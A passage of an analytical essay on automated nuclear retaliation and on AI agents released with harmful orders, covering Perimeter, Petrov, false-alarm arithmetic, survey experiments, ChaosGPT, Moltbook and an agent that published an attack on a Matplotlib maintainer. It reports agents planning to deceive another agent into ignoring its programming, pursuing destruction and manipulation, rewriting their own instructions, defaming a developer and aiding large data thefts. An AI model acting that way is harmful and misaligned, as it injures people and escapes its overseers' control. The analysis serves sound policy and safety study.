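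Submarines don't fully answer the fear of decapitation, because a surviving submarine still needs an order. O'Brien suggested mobile command posts, duplicate communications, sealed letters like Britain's, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. Each of these deals with a dead or unreachable leader and leaves the decision to a person. Automation adds speed, which matters mostly for the bombers and land-based missiles that an attacker could catch at their bases. The dispute is therefore partly about how much an enemy who already expects retaliation from submarines would also fear the bombers and land-based missiles.

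O'Brien wanted artificial intelligence to find connections in intelligence while they were still useful, but he wanted people to decide what to do about them. In 1962 American analysts had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a base known to store nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. They didn't connect the pictures until January 1963, after the missile crisis was over and after American commanders had planned to bomb and invade the island.

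A country other than the United States may be the most likely to build a new dead hand. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that automation appeals most to states that doubt they could retaliate without it. It may also appeal to a government that fears a coup, because it could let a few trusted people control the whole arsenal.

### Five missiles on 26 September 1983

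Critics of automation usually mention Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On 26 September 1983, he was in charge at the command centre for the satellites that watched for American launches. The system reported one missile, then four more. Petrov decided that the warning was an error and reported it as a false alarm.

He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, that he didn't much trust the satellite system, which was new, and that the ground radars had detected nothing. Soviet investigators eventually blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

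Petrov, often called the man who saved the world, controlled no missiles. His job was to judge the satellite warning and report it to his superiors. If he had reported the attack as real, the General Staff and the political leadership would have had to decide what to do. They would also have waited for radar confirmation, according to General Korobushin, and there were no missiles for the radars to detect. Perimeter could not have fired either, because it wasn't yet in service and no warheads had exploded.

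Petrov could have set off a dangerous nuclear alert among leaders who thought an American attack was likely and who would have had perhaps a quarter of an hour to decide how to respond. His decision stopped the false warning early, but several other people could still have stopped it later if he had not.

The Petrov case is weaker evidence against Lowther and McGiffin's proposal than their critics suggest. Their design requires radar to confirm what the satellites detect, so the same sunlight would not have triggered it. But Petrov also relied on his belief that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, which neither satellites nor radar can measure. A programmer could make that belief a rule, but an enemy who learned of the rule could keep an attack below its limit, as with Kahn's threshold of five explosions.

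Horowitz told the Bulletin he worries that a future Petrov won't use his judgment, "or that there is no Petrov." He was referring to automation bias, the tendency to trust what a machine reports. In one study, pilots said they would not believe an automatic engine-fire warning without other evidence, but in a simulator they believed it and later remembered supporting evidence that had never existed. The manual mode has this problem too. A frightened president would see a recommended response on a screen, labelled as his own earlier choice, and might find it very hard to reject.

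### How often an alarm is right

As an invented example, suppose that a real attack comes on 1 day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. A seemingly very good sensor catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 peaceful day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years.

Over a million days there would be about 10 attacks, and the sensor would catch 9.9 of them. There would also be about 100 false alarms. So of roughly 110 alarms, only 9.9 would be genuine, which is 9%. The same calculation as a formula is

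(0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.09.

Attacks are so rare that even a sensor that seldom makes mistakes would raise far more false alarms than real ones. A machine that fired at every alarm from this sensor would be wrong ten times out of eleven.

A system could add a second sensor of the same quality and fire only if both raise the alarm. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. In a million days, there would be 0.01 false double alarms and 9.8 genuine ones, so a double alarm would be genuine about 99.9% of the time. However, the pair would miss about 2% of attacks instead of 1%.

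Adding one more sensor brings a large improvement, and this is the best argument for Lowther and McGiffin's safeguards. American warning officers already check a satellite's detection of a missile's heat against long-range radar, and the proposed system would keep this check. Wherever it used artificial intelligence, several algorithms of different designs would also have to agree before the system passed the data on, and a person would step in if they didn't. Lowther and McGiffin compare the algorithms to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. They also rule out general artificial intelligence, so the system would perform a set of narrow tasks and the president's earlier choices would determine the response.

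They add that the United States has had about three dozen accidents involving nuclear weapons since 1950, none of which caused a nuclear explosion, because the weapons had redundant safety features. The comparison is only partly fair, because an extra check on a retaliation system may also stop it from responding to a real attack, a drawback that an extra lock on a bomb in storage doesn't have.

The 99.9% figure assumes that the two sensors' errors are independent. Suppose instead that some share of each sensor's false alarms has a cause that triggers both at once.

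| Share of false alarms that fool both sensors | False double alarms in a million days | Chance that a double alarm is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.11 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 49% |
| All | 100 | 9% |

If only one false alarm in a hundred has a shared cause, false double alarms are about a hundred times more common than they would be if the sensors failed independently. Adding a third sensor with the same weakness hardly helps, because alarms from all three would still be false about 9% of the time.

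If a country switches to automatic retaliation only in a crisis, when the chance of an attack has risen to, say, 1 in 1,000 a day, an alarm from even a single sensor is genuine about 91% of the time. But crises probably also produce more false alarms, and if these become ten times as common, the figure falls to about 50%.

### Errors that sensors share

An infrared satellite and a radar work on different physical principles, so most natural accidents will cause a false alarm in only one of them. Sunlight reflected off clouds, for example, can trigger the satellite but not the radar. Lowther and McGiffin would have a strong case if nature were the only source of error.

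But the two sensors may send their reports to the same computer, and an error there could make both appear to have detected an attack. In November 1979, screens at the American warning centre showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found that they had detected nothing, and recognised the alarm as false.

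Software can share weaknesses too. Horowitz and colleagues noted in 2019 that neural networks, the type of program behind most recent progress in artificial intelligence, were widely vulnerable to false data designed to fool them, and would misread it with high confidence. Researchers had only partial defences. Someone could also tamper with the training data. Two networks with different designs may therefore be less independent than they look. Older programs that follow written rules avoid some of these problems, and aircraft and power stations have used them for decades, but they often do badly in situations their designers didn't foresee.

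The shortage of data makes this worse. No country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so, as Horowitz told the Bulletin, a program meant to recognise such an attack has to be trained on simulations. If the simulations are wrong, every program trained on them may be wrong in the same way. Lowther and McGiffin point out that the existing warning system collects abundant data. That data presumably includes many test flights, which can help train a program to recognise a missile launch but not the start of a nuclear war. Lowther argued in 2019 that the limits of artificial intelligence might not last another ten years. Programs have improved enormously since then, but there is still no data from a real nuclear missile attack to train them on.

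The other difficulty is that enemies look for errors that sensors share. O'Brien argued that an adversary would feed American sensors misleading data before a crisis, and that fighting with conventional weapons would soon damage the satellites and networks that carry nuclear warnings. He added that commanders in a war may not know what is real, unlike Go players, who can always see where the stones are.

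The designer then has to decide how the system should respond if the radar stops reporting. If the system needs both sensors, an enemy can prevent automatic retaliation by destroying the radar. If it can act on the satellite alone, it again relies on a single sensor, during a war. Calling in a person when the algorithms disagree is sensible, but it leaves the president to decide the most confusing cases with even less time. It also doesn't require anyone to check the result when the algorithms agree but are wrong.

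The sensors are also poorly suited to the threat. Lowther and McGiffin worry about stealthy cruise missiles because they are hard to detect on radar. O'Brien notes that cruise missile launches are also hard to detect because their plumes are small. Automation can't speed up the response to a missile that hasn't been detected, and a 99% chance of detection is far too generous for these weapons.

### What governments have promised

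Official statements mostly favor human control rather than automatic launch. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly said they would keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

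The western statement is broader, since it covers the information that reaches the leader as well as the decision. Neither statement specifies when a person has to exercise control. Lowther and McGiffin could say that their president does decide, though months in advance, and that their system avoids giving decision-making authority to artificial intelligence. A critic would answer that the president only made a choice about an imagined attack. A pledge that a person must be able to approve or abort a launch after the alarm would rule out the automatic mode much more clearly.

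American law is similarly open to argument. The Congressional Research Service, quoted in the 2024 article, states that the president alone can authorise the use of nuclear weapons and that neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. In its annual defence act of December 2024, Congress declared that artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions, but this is a statement of policy and carries no penalty. A president who wanted an automatic mode might also argue that turning it on counts as the positive human action.

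Russia has made no comparable public pledge. If Perimeter still has a crew that can refuse to fire, Russia could perhaps make one without changing its equipment. North Korea has, at least formally, moved in the opposite direction, with a 2022 law that provides for an "automatic" nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. "Automatic" may refer to standing orders for officers rather than a machine. The threat is also easy to make, as was Khrushchev's that rockets would "fly automatically".

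In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution adopted on 1 December, the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. It warned that AI in these systems could malfunction, be hacked or produce false outputs, and urged nuclear-weapon states to declare that the systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

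The disarmament committee had approved the text on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly's vote was 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. China must have abstained, because it is not on that list and RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

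| Country | Public position on human control of nuclear use | Vote on the 2025 resolution |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Joint statements in 2022 and 2024, and a policy statement in law | Against |
| Britain | Joint statement in 2022 | Against |
| France | Joint statement in 2022 | Against |
| China | Joint statement with the United States in 2024 | Abstained |
| Russia | No comparable pledge | Against |
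| North Korea | Law of 2022 provides for an "automatic" strike | Against |

Three governments that had promised human control voted against a resolution demanding it, though this didn't cancel their promises. The resolution may have asked for more than they wanted to accept, because it covers whole command systems, not only the decision to fire, and asks governments to publish how they will keep control. Britain and France don't seem to object to every UN text on the subject. On the same day, the Assembly passed a broader resolution on military uses of artificial intelligence by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and Britain and France neither opposed it nor abstained. The United States and Russia voted against both resolutions.

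General Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't legally binding. The states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, failed to agree on anything stronger. Their review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

The Assembly had put nuclear command systems on its agenda again for the session that began in September 2026. In the committee's debate on 19 October, the Indian representative Manish Tewari said India's position was that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) also quotes him acknowledging that artificial intelligence in nuclear command "raises real questions".

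On 4 December the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. According to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), all nine of those states had boycotted the conference.

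## Whether automatic threats are believed

The case for an automatic retaliation system assumes that an adversary will believe an automatic threat more readily than a leader's. There is little historical evidence on this, because the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret and no state is known to have openly used such a system to get its way in a crisis. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested the assumption with three survey experiments in Britain, two on members of the public and one on Members of Parliament.

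Joshua Schwartz studies international relations at Carnegie Mellon University, and Michael Horowitz is the political scientist who worried about a future without someone like Petrov. They expected automation to commit a leader more firmly than a public threat would, because a computer will launch however terrible the consequences, unless someone has programmed it not to.

### An invasion in 2030

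The participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2030. In the scenario, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin is still in power, and Russia has invaded Estonia. Estonia belongs to NATO, so Britain is obliged to help defend it. Putin warns that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

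In one version, Putin would make the final decision on whether to launch the weapon. In the other, he announces that Russia's AI systems would launch it automatically if the country's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on.

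*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains why Putin threatens to use one weapon instead of hundreds. People might have dismissed the larger threat, since carrying it out would probably lead to Russia's destruction.

The participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line. They also said whether Britain should join its allies in crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz used the first answer to measure the threat's credibility and the second to measure its effectiveness. They registered their predictions before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose a theory afterwards to fit the results.

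### What the public and the MPs answered

The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 British citizens, with about half reading each version. On average, people put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher when a computer would decide. They were also less willing to cross the line, with 20% strongly opposed in the automated version and 10.9% in the other. Support for crossing it was still between 42% and 47%.

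The wording may have exaggerated the difference. It stated that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, which seems to rule out any override, though a real system might well have one. So in February 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment on about 1,060 people without that sentence or the matching one about Putin. People still found the automated threat more credible. They were also somewhat more opposed to crossing the line, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

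In October 2024, 117 MPs took part. Because there were so few, each read both versions, in random order. They put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5% if Putin decided and 39.1% if the computer did. Yet support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower in the automated version. If automation made no difference, a gap that large would occur only about one time in fifty.

| Effect of automation | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
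|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |
| Willingness to cross the line | Lower | Slightly lower, possibly by chance | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

The MPs' sample was small, but it was probably large enough to detect an effect like the 12-point one among the public. Before reading either nuclear threat, the MPs had read a vaguer warning from Putin that didn't mention nuclear weapons. Their estimate of the chance of nuclear use rose by about four points between that warning and his explicit threat, and even this smaller change was statistically significant.

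Information in a survey can change officials' beliefs about nuclear threats. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment on British parliamentarians and on British and American government employees. Participants considered a nuclear threat between other countries more credible when they read that public opinion favoured using the weapons. So the MPs in the Estonia study could probably have changed their estimates, but automation gave most of them little reason to.

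A leader can make a nuclear threat more credible without automating it, by making it explicit. In the first public study, 35% thought nuclear use more likely than not after the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit nuclear threat, whether or not it was automated. Among MPs, nearly all the increase in credibility came from making the threat explicit, and automating it added about half a point.

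### Fear, spending and accidents

Schwartz and Horowitz predicted that automation would also harm Russia's interests by making the British more afraid of Russia, and therefore keener to spend money on defence and keep their own nuclear weapons. In the first public study, fear and support for these policies were not significantly higher with automation than when Putin kept the decision. People were already alarmed and few favoured disarmament, so there may have been little room for fear to rise or support for disarmament to fall.

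Compared with the vague warning, though, explicit nuclear threats did increase fear, support for much higher defence spending, and opposition to disarmament. Leaders usually prefer vague threats, so a government that automated its threats might give up vagueness as well as control. Automation would then do that government more harm than the comparison between Putin and the computer suggests. But the harm would come later than the benefits, because new weapons take years to buy, and a leader in the middle of a crisis may not care much about later harm.

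In the first study, automation added over 13 points to the public's estimate of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO stayed behind the line. The MPs' estimates did not differ significantly, at 26.3% with Putin in charge and 28.2% with the computer. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have had more faith in the testing a government would do first.

They also suggest that fear of accidents could help the threatener, because a frightened adversary may back down. This is only partly convincing, because a risk of accidents that is the same whether or not the adversary backs down gives it no extra reason to do so. In the first study, automation raised the estimated chance of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line and about 13 points if it didn't. Taken literally, these answers mean that crossing the line added no more danger with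 a computer in charge than with Putin in charge.

The MPs' answers follow the same pattern. Crossing the line added about 12 points to their estimate of the danger when Putin was in charge, and about 11 when the computer was. Perhaps some participants assumed that backing down would end the crisis sooner, and that Russia would then switch the system off before it malfunctioned. That would be a good reason to comply. Others may never have compared the two risks, since they answered a separate question about each.

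### Backing down without believing more

Automation made the MPs more willing to back down, even though it didn't make them think nuclear use was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for this. One is that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with it, so they may have chosen to avoid the worst outcome. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is safer to believe in God because the punishment for wrongly disbelieving would be infinite.

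The comparison doesn't quite work. If nuclear war counts as infinitely bad, a 38.5% chance of it is reason enough to back down, with or without a computer. If it is very bad but not infinitely so, someone who weighs each outcome by its probability should treat a firm estimate of 39% the same as a probability that is equally likely to be 9% or 69%. The MPs may still have disliked the unfamiliar odds, as many people do, but the survey can't confirm this because it collected only a single estimate, not how sure they were of it.

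The other explanation is that MPs thought they could justify a retreat to voters more easily by pointing to an unprecedented machine. This fits the MPs' answers better, because it doesn't require them to believe that the computer made nuclear war more likely. If so, the automatic system works partly as an excuse for backing down, and whoever makes the threat might get the same result with something else new and alarming.

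### Proving that the system is on

All the participants were told that the intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat, which may be the hardest condition to meet in practice. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, point out that a state is very unlikely to share its source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Even if the state did share it, the enemy couldn't be sure that the military was running the same code, or that nobody had kept a way to override it.

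An adversary would also have good reasons to doubt an automatic threat. Leaders dislike giving up control over important decisions, especially one as important as a nuclear launch. And if automatic threats work better than ordinary ones, a leader can try to get the advantage by announcing a system that doesn't exist.

A state could demonstrate its system, but a successful launch wouldn't show whether a person had ordered it, as with the Soviet missile test of 1984. A leader could also stake his reputation on a public announcement. But he would lose his reputation only if somebody exposed the bluff, and the surest way to do that is to commit the act that is supposed to trigger the launch.

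Schwartz and Horowitz think adversaries would take a claim to have built an automatic system more seriously from a leader who was losing a war, or from an autocrat known to distrust his own army. Recent progress in artificial intelligence also makes it more plausible that a state could build such a system. Spies or intercepted messages might then confirm whether it had built one.

They argue that a reasonable chance that the system is on may be enough to deter an adversary, even without certainty. The first study allows a rough estimate of how much doubt would reduce the effect. If confirmed automation adds 12.3 points to the perceived chance of nuclear use, someone who thinks the system is 50% likely to be on should add about 6 points, and someone who thinks it 25% likely should add about 3. This assumes that a doubtful claim does no harm, but a leader who seems to be bluffing about the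 automation may also lose credibility on the nuclear threat itself. Schwartz and Horowitz left the effect of such doubts to future research.

### A questionnaire is not a crisis

The MPs who answered the survey had nothing at stake. In a real crisis, a prime minister would hear from generals, allies and frightened voters, and might be much more cautious or much more stubborn than the survey suggests. Most MPs would also have little say in a decision to use missiles or aircraft.

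Answers to questions about nuclear weapons can depend heavily on how researchers ask them. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans in which several psychological biases increased support for nuclear strikes. According to Scientific American, people's answers changed a lot depending on how the researchers presented the options. The participants were deciding whether to approve a strike, not whether to believe an enemy's threat, so this is only indirect evidence about the British surveys. Still, the effect on willingness to cross the line became less certain once Schwartz and Horowitz removed one sentence about the computer.

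No other researchers are known to have replicated these results. All three studies used British participants and the same hypothetical invasion of Estonia, so it isn't clear whether the results would hold in another country or a less extreme crisis. In August 2026 Schwartz and Horowitz called the effects "meaningful but modest" and acknowledged the inconsistency in the MPs' answers. Schwartz, Horowitz and Panda discussed the work later that month on a podcast, *Automating Nuclear Threats in the Age of AI* (2026). *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues more broadly that fear of artificial intelligence launching nuclear weapons distracts researchers and governments from more realistic threats, though it does not criticize the experiments.

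### Using the threat to keep conquered land

Unlike the builders of Perimeter, Russia in the Estonian scenario has started the war and uses an automatic threat to stop anyone from reversing its conquest. Once its troops are in place and the system is on, NATO has to choose between accepting the loss and risking nuclear war. The system is much easier to set off than Perimeter, since aircraft alone can trigger it. A radar operator who mistook a training flight for an attack could normally correct the error, but this system might fire first.

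Many scholars doubt that nuclear threats can help an aggressor. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann concluded that such blackmail fails because nobody believes the threat. Sceptics often cite the Kargil War of 1999, when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear arsenal would make India accept its gains, but India fought back. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation might make such threats more believable. Their surveys of the public give that idea some support, but the MPs' estimates don't.

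A country losing a conventional war might be tempted to make an automatic threat anyway. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly suggests that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states losing ground, and that not every nuclear power would respect a ban.

Even a threat that everyone believes may not prevent war if both sides are trying to gain something. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes simulated nuclear crises in which language models played the opposing leaders. When Claude played both sides, each side's threats were highly credible, but nuclear weapons had been used by the fourth turn and the crisis ended by the seventh. One pairing of language models is weak evidence about human leaders, and people can respond differently when the deaths would be real. Still, the result illustrates why a reputation for carrying out threats can encourage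 aggression as well as prevent it.

Schwartz and Horowitz advise NATO countries not to build automatic launch systems. To prepare for an adversary that does, they want governments to run war games and threaten economic sanctions in advance. They also recommend strengthening second-strike forces, so that fewer states feel they need automation to protect themselves from decapitation. Finally, they propose a treaty against automated launch. A government would have as much trouble proving that it has no such system as proving that its system is on, and they concede that verifying the treaty might be impossible.

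## ChaosGPT and agents released with destructive orders

In April 2023, an anonymous hobbyist released ChaosGPT, an agent with an order to destroy humanity, and posted a video of the result. The hobbyist made no demands of anyone, whereas a government that automates its retaliation wants to change its adversary's behavior.

### Five goals and a loop

ChaosGPT was a modified version of Auto-GPT, a then-new open-source program that turned OpenAI's language models into agents. People mostly used Auto-GPT for tasks like developing a business idea. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the maker told the model to play a destructive, power-hungry and manipulative AI, and gave it five goals: destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control people through manipulation, and attain immortality. The program could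 browse the web, save files, run code and talk to other agents.

Auto-GPT ran the usual agent loop of planning, acting and reading the result, but also had the model criticise each step before planning the next. Its "continuous mode" skipped the user's approval. A later edition of AutoGPT's user guide warns that this mode may make an agent run forever or do things its user would not usually authorise. Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To “Destroy Humanity”* (2023) describes a similar warning at the start of the video, so ChaosGPT's maker had seen one.

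An agent with goals like these could run forever, because it can never finish attaining immortality the way it can finish a business plan.

Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, one of the earliest reports, describes how ChaosGPT searched for the most destructive weapons and found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet hydrogen bomb tested in 1961. It then planned to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons. Later it gave some of the research to a second agent, which replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT wrote a plan to deceive the second agent and tell it to ignore its programming. When this failed, ChaosGPT went back to searching on its own. The Decoder noticed that ChaosGPT also planned to gain power by manipulating people, but only within the law.

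At the time of Vice's report, the agent's only effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers. The first was a question about what would happen if the agent got hold of a Tsar Bomba, and the second, posted fifteen minutes later, was a call to eliminate human beings. Within a week the second tweet had about 112,000 views and the video more than 119,000, according to Know Your Meme's *Choasgpt*. Press coverage probably explains most of that audience, since the tweets weren't especially persuasive.

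By 9 April the account was replying to other users and had promised one of them a reward under its rule. Know Your Meme's timeline ends there, and none of these early reports mentions an announcement that the project had ended.

### Who could have stopped it

The maker could have stopped it most easily. Auto-GPT's guide gives a two-key shortcut that exits the program, and also describes a setting that limits how many steps an agent takes in continuous mode. A user on OpenAI's developer forum, in a thread called *ChaosGPT*, pointed out that the agent would stop whenever its owner's laptop was off. (The same user asked how anyone knew it was running at all. That was a fair question, because the maker controlled the Twitter account and could have written any of the posts by hand.)

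OpenAI, which supplied the model, and Twitter, the agent's only outlet, could each have cut it off too. None of the early reports mentions either company doing so. In a different case, OpenAI (2024) banned the user behind posts on X (formerly Twitter) that seemed designed to start arguments, and X suspended the account that posted them.

A company can use these vetoes only after it notices the agent. ChaosGPT was easy to notice because its maker put it on YouTube. Banning one account also does little to stop somebody else from downloading the same program and typing in the same goals.

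The maker gave up only approval, one of the three decisions that make up the human veto. They chose to arm the agent and could still abort it, as long as they were paying attention. Giving up approval was a real loss of control, but it left the agent far from unstoppable.

### Why anyone would do this

The maker said very little about why they built ChaosGPT. They titled the video "ChaosGPT: Empowering GPT with Internet and Memory to Destroy Humanity" and explained in its description that the program was a modified Auto-GPT using OpenAI's official service. Any account of the motive must therefore rest mostly on what the maker did.

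Malice seems the least likely explanation. Someone who seriously wanted to kill people would have little reason to film the attempt, link to it publicly or run it through the servers of a company that could cut it off. An incompetent attacker might do the same, but nothing in the reports suggests that the maker expected the plan to work.

A joke is a better explanation. The Decoder called the experiment macabre or entertaining, depending on the reader's point of view, and Vice's reporter found it funny, although a user on Auto-GPT's chat server did not. It could also have been a demonstration, because the video shows the model's stated reasons for each step, which would interest people curious about how such agents behave. The maker clearly wanted publicity, having set up YouTube and Twitter accounts in the agent's name. Perhaps they also meant to warn people, and the video may have had that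 effect on some viewers, but its title and description show no sign of a warning.

None of these motives requires an agent that nobody can stop. A joke is just as funny if its author can close the program, and a demonstration is arguably better because the author can run it again. ChaosGPT was also not a commitment device, because its maker named no act that would trigger the harm and offered nobody a way to avoid it. Even if they had, they could have cancelled the threat by pressing two keys, as everyone who understood the program knew.

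A warning could become a commitment if it came with a demand. For example, someone could announce that they would release a dangerous agent unless governments regulated AI by a certain date. They would need to convince people that the agent was dangerous and that they would release it. In 2023, convincing people of the danger would have been harder than convincing them of the intent to release it.

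### Later agents with harmful orders

Few documented later cases closely resemble ChaosGPT. This is only weak evidence that such releases are rare, because an agent that runs briefly on someone's laptop and achieves nothing will usually leave no public trace.

People have given agents harmful orders for more practical reasons. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* describes an attack on nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The attack exposed about 400 million tax, patient, electoral and other records. The attacker gave tasks to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and left them to work out the steps. The article also reports that a Chinese-speaking group used swarms of agents against about 50 organisations.

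Like ChaosGPT's maker, these attackers let their agents take many steps without approval, and they did far more damage. Running an agent continuously saves criminals labour, but a thief wants the stolen data and so has good reason to keep the ability to redirect the agent or call it off. An agent that ignored its owner would therefore be less useful to them.

Orders to survive or spread are also poorly documented outside laboratories. ChaosGPT's fifth goal was immortality, but the early reports describe no attempt to copy itself or find another computer. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* covers a later controlled study in which researchers had models copy themselves. Security experts quoted there were sceptical about the immediate danger, because the largest models take up hundreds of gigabytes and moving one around a monitored network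 would produce a lot of suspicious traffic. Some builders are working on the separate problem of getting agents to pay for their own upkeep.

### The manifestos on Moltbook

In early 2026, posts on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, briefly made it look as though thousands of agents had adopted ChaosGPT's goals by themselves. The site opened on 28 January, and humans were supposed to watch without posting. Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* reports that by 2 February the site claimed over 1.5 million agents, and that some had posted about inventing secret languages and planning a "total purge" of humanity. The Express Tribune's *Moltbook* quotes a manifesto in which an agent named "Evil" promised to end the age of humans.

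The security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million agents. Fortune (2026) reports that Moltbook also could not tell a real agent from a simple script. According to the Dong-A Ilbo, MIT Technology Review found that people pretending to be bots had written many of the posts.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure how much of the activity was human. Most agents on the site ran on OpenClaw, a program that wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read and perhaps post. If a person repeatedly prompts the agent, the posts should come at irregular times. For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. A result of 0.3 means the gaps vary little, as they would if a timer controlled them, while a result of 2 means they vary widely.

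Of 9,838 accounts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li counted as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which he counted as human-influenced. The account that first posted anti-human content scored 0.88, between the two thresholds, so its timing doesn't show whether a person was behind it. A security breach provides better evidence. It took the site offline for about 44 hours, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of all posts before the breach to 0.06% afterwards. Li concludes that these posts depended on people.

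The method is clever but rather rough. An agent might post irregularly because its computer keeps crashing, and Li found no link between an account's timing and either its content or its owner's profile. He also explains the restart inconsistently, writing in one place that every agent needed manual reconnection and in another that those that posted regularly resumed without it. Anti-human posts might also have fallen because the joke was no longer funny after a week. Still, Li's figures and Wiz's both make it unsafe to assume that an agent came up with a threatening Moltbook post alone.

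Regular timing doesn't show that the ideas were the agent's own, either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people write the files that set a Moltbook agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and can configure it to spread spam or manipulate others. An owner could write "you hate humanity" in such a file and leave the agent running unattended. It would then post manifestos on schedule and look autonomous by Li's measure. That would be a small-scale ChaosGPT, whereas someone who types manifestos under an agent's name still controls everything it posts.

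The shutdown also shows how much power the site's operators had. Of the 629 accounts that Li first classed as autonomous, 474 posted nothing in the later part of his study. He thinks many were abandoned experiments. An agent that needs a person to log it back in stops running soon after its owner loses interest.

### An agent left to get on with it

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement to the library. Willison (2026) recounts that the proposal was clearly the work of an AI and that Shambaugh closed it. The agent responded with a link to a blog post that attacked him personally and accused him of prejudice.

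The operator of the AI agent MJ Rathbun came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The agent was meant to find and fix errors in scientific software. Shambaugh reproduces the operator's statement in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went online.

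The file describing the agent's personality called it a "scientific programming God", told it not to back down when it was right, and forbade it to be an "asshole", but did not order it to harm anyone. The agent may have written some of those lines itself. OpenClaw's standard file invites an agent to rewrite its own instructions, and the operator didn't know when the line about not backing down had appeared. So a person who releases an agent with harmless orders can't be sure it will still have the same orders a week later.

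Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that its operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. The agent researched and published long posts faster than a person could have written them by hand, and the posts contained the kind of invented facts that language models produce. But nobody can verify the operator's story, and the operator could have sent the agent instructions at any time. The odds are Shambaugh's own judgment as the target of the attack, though he does set out the evidence against his view.

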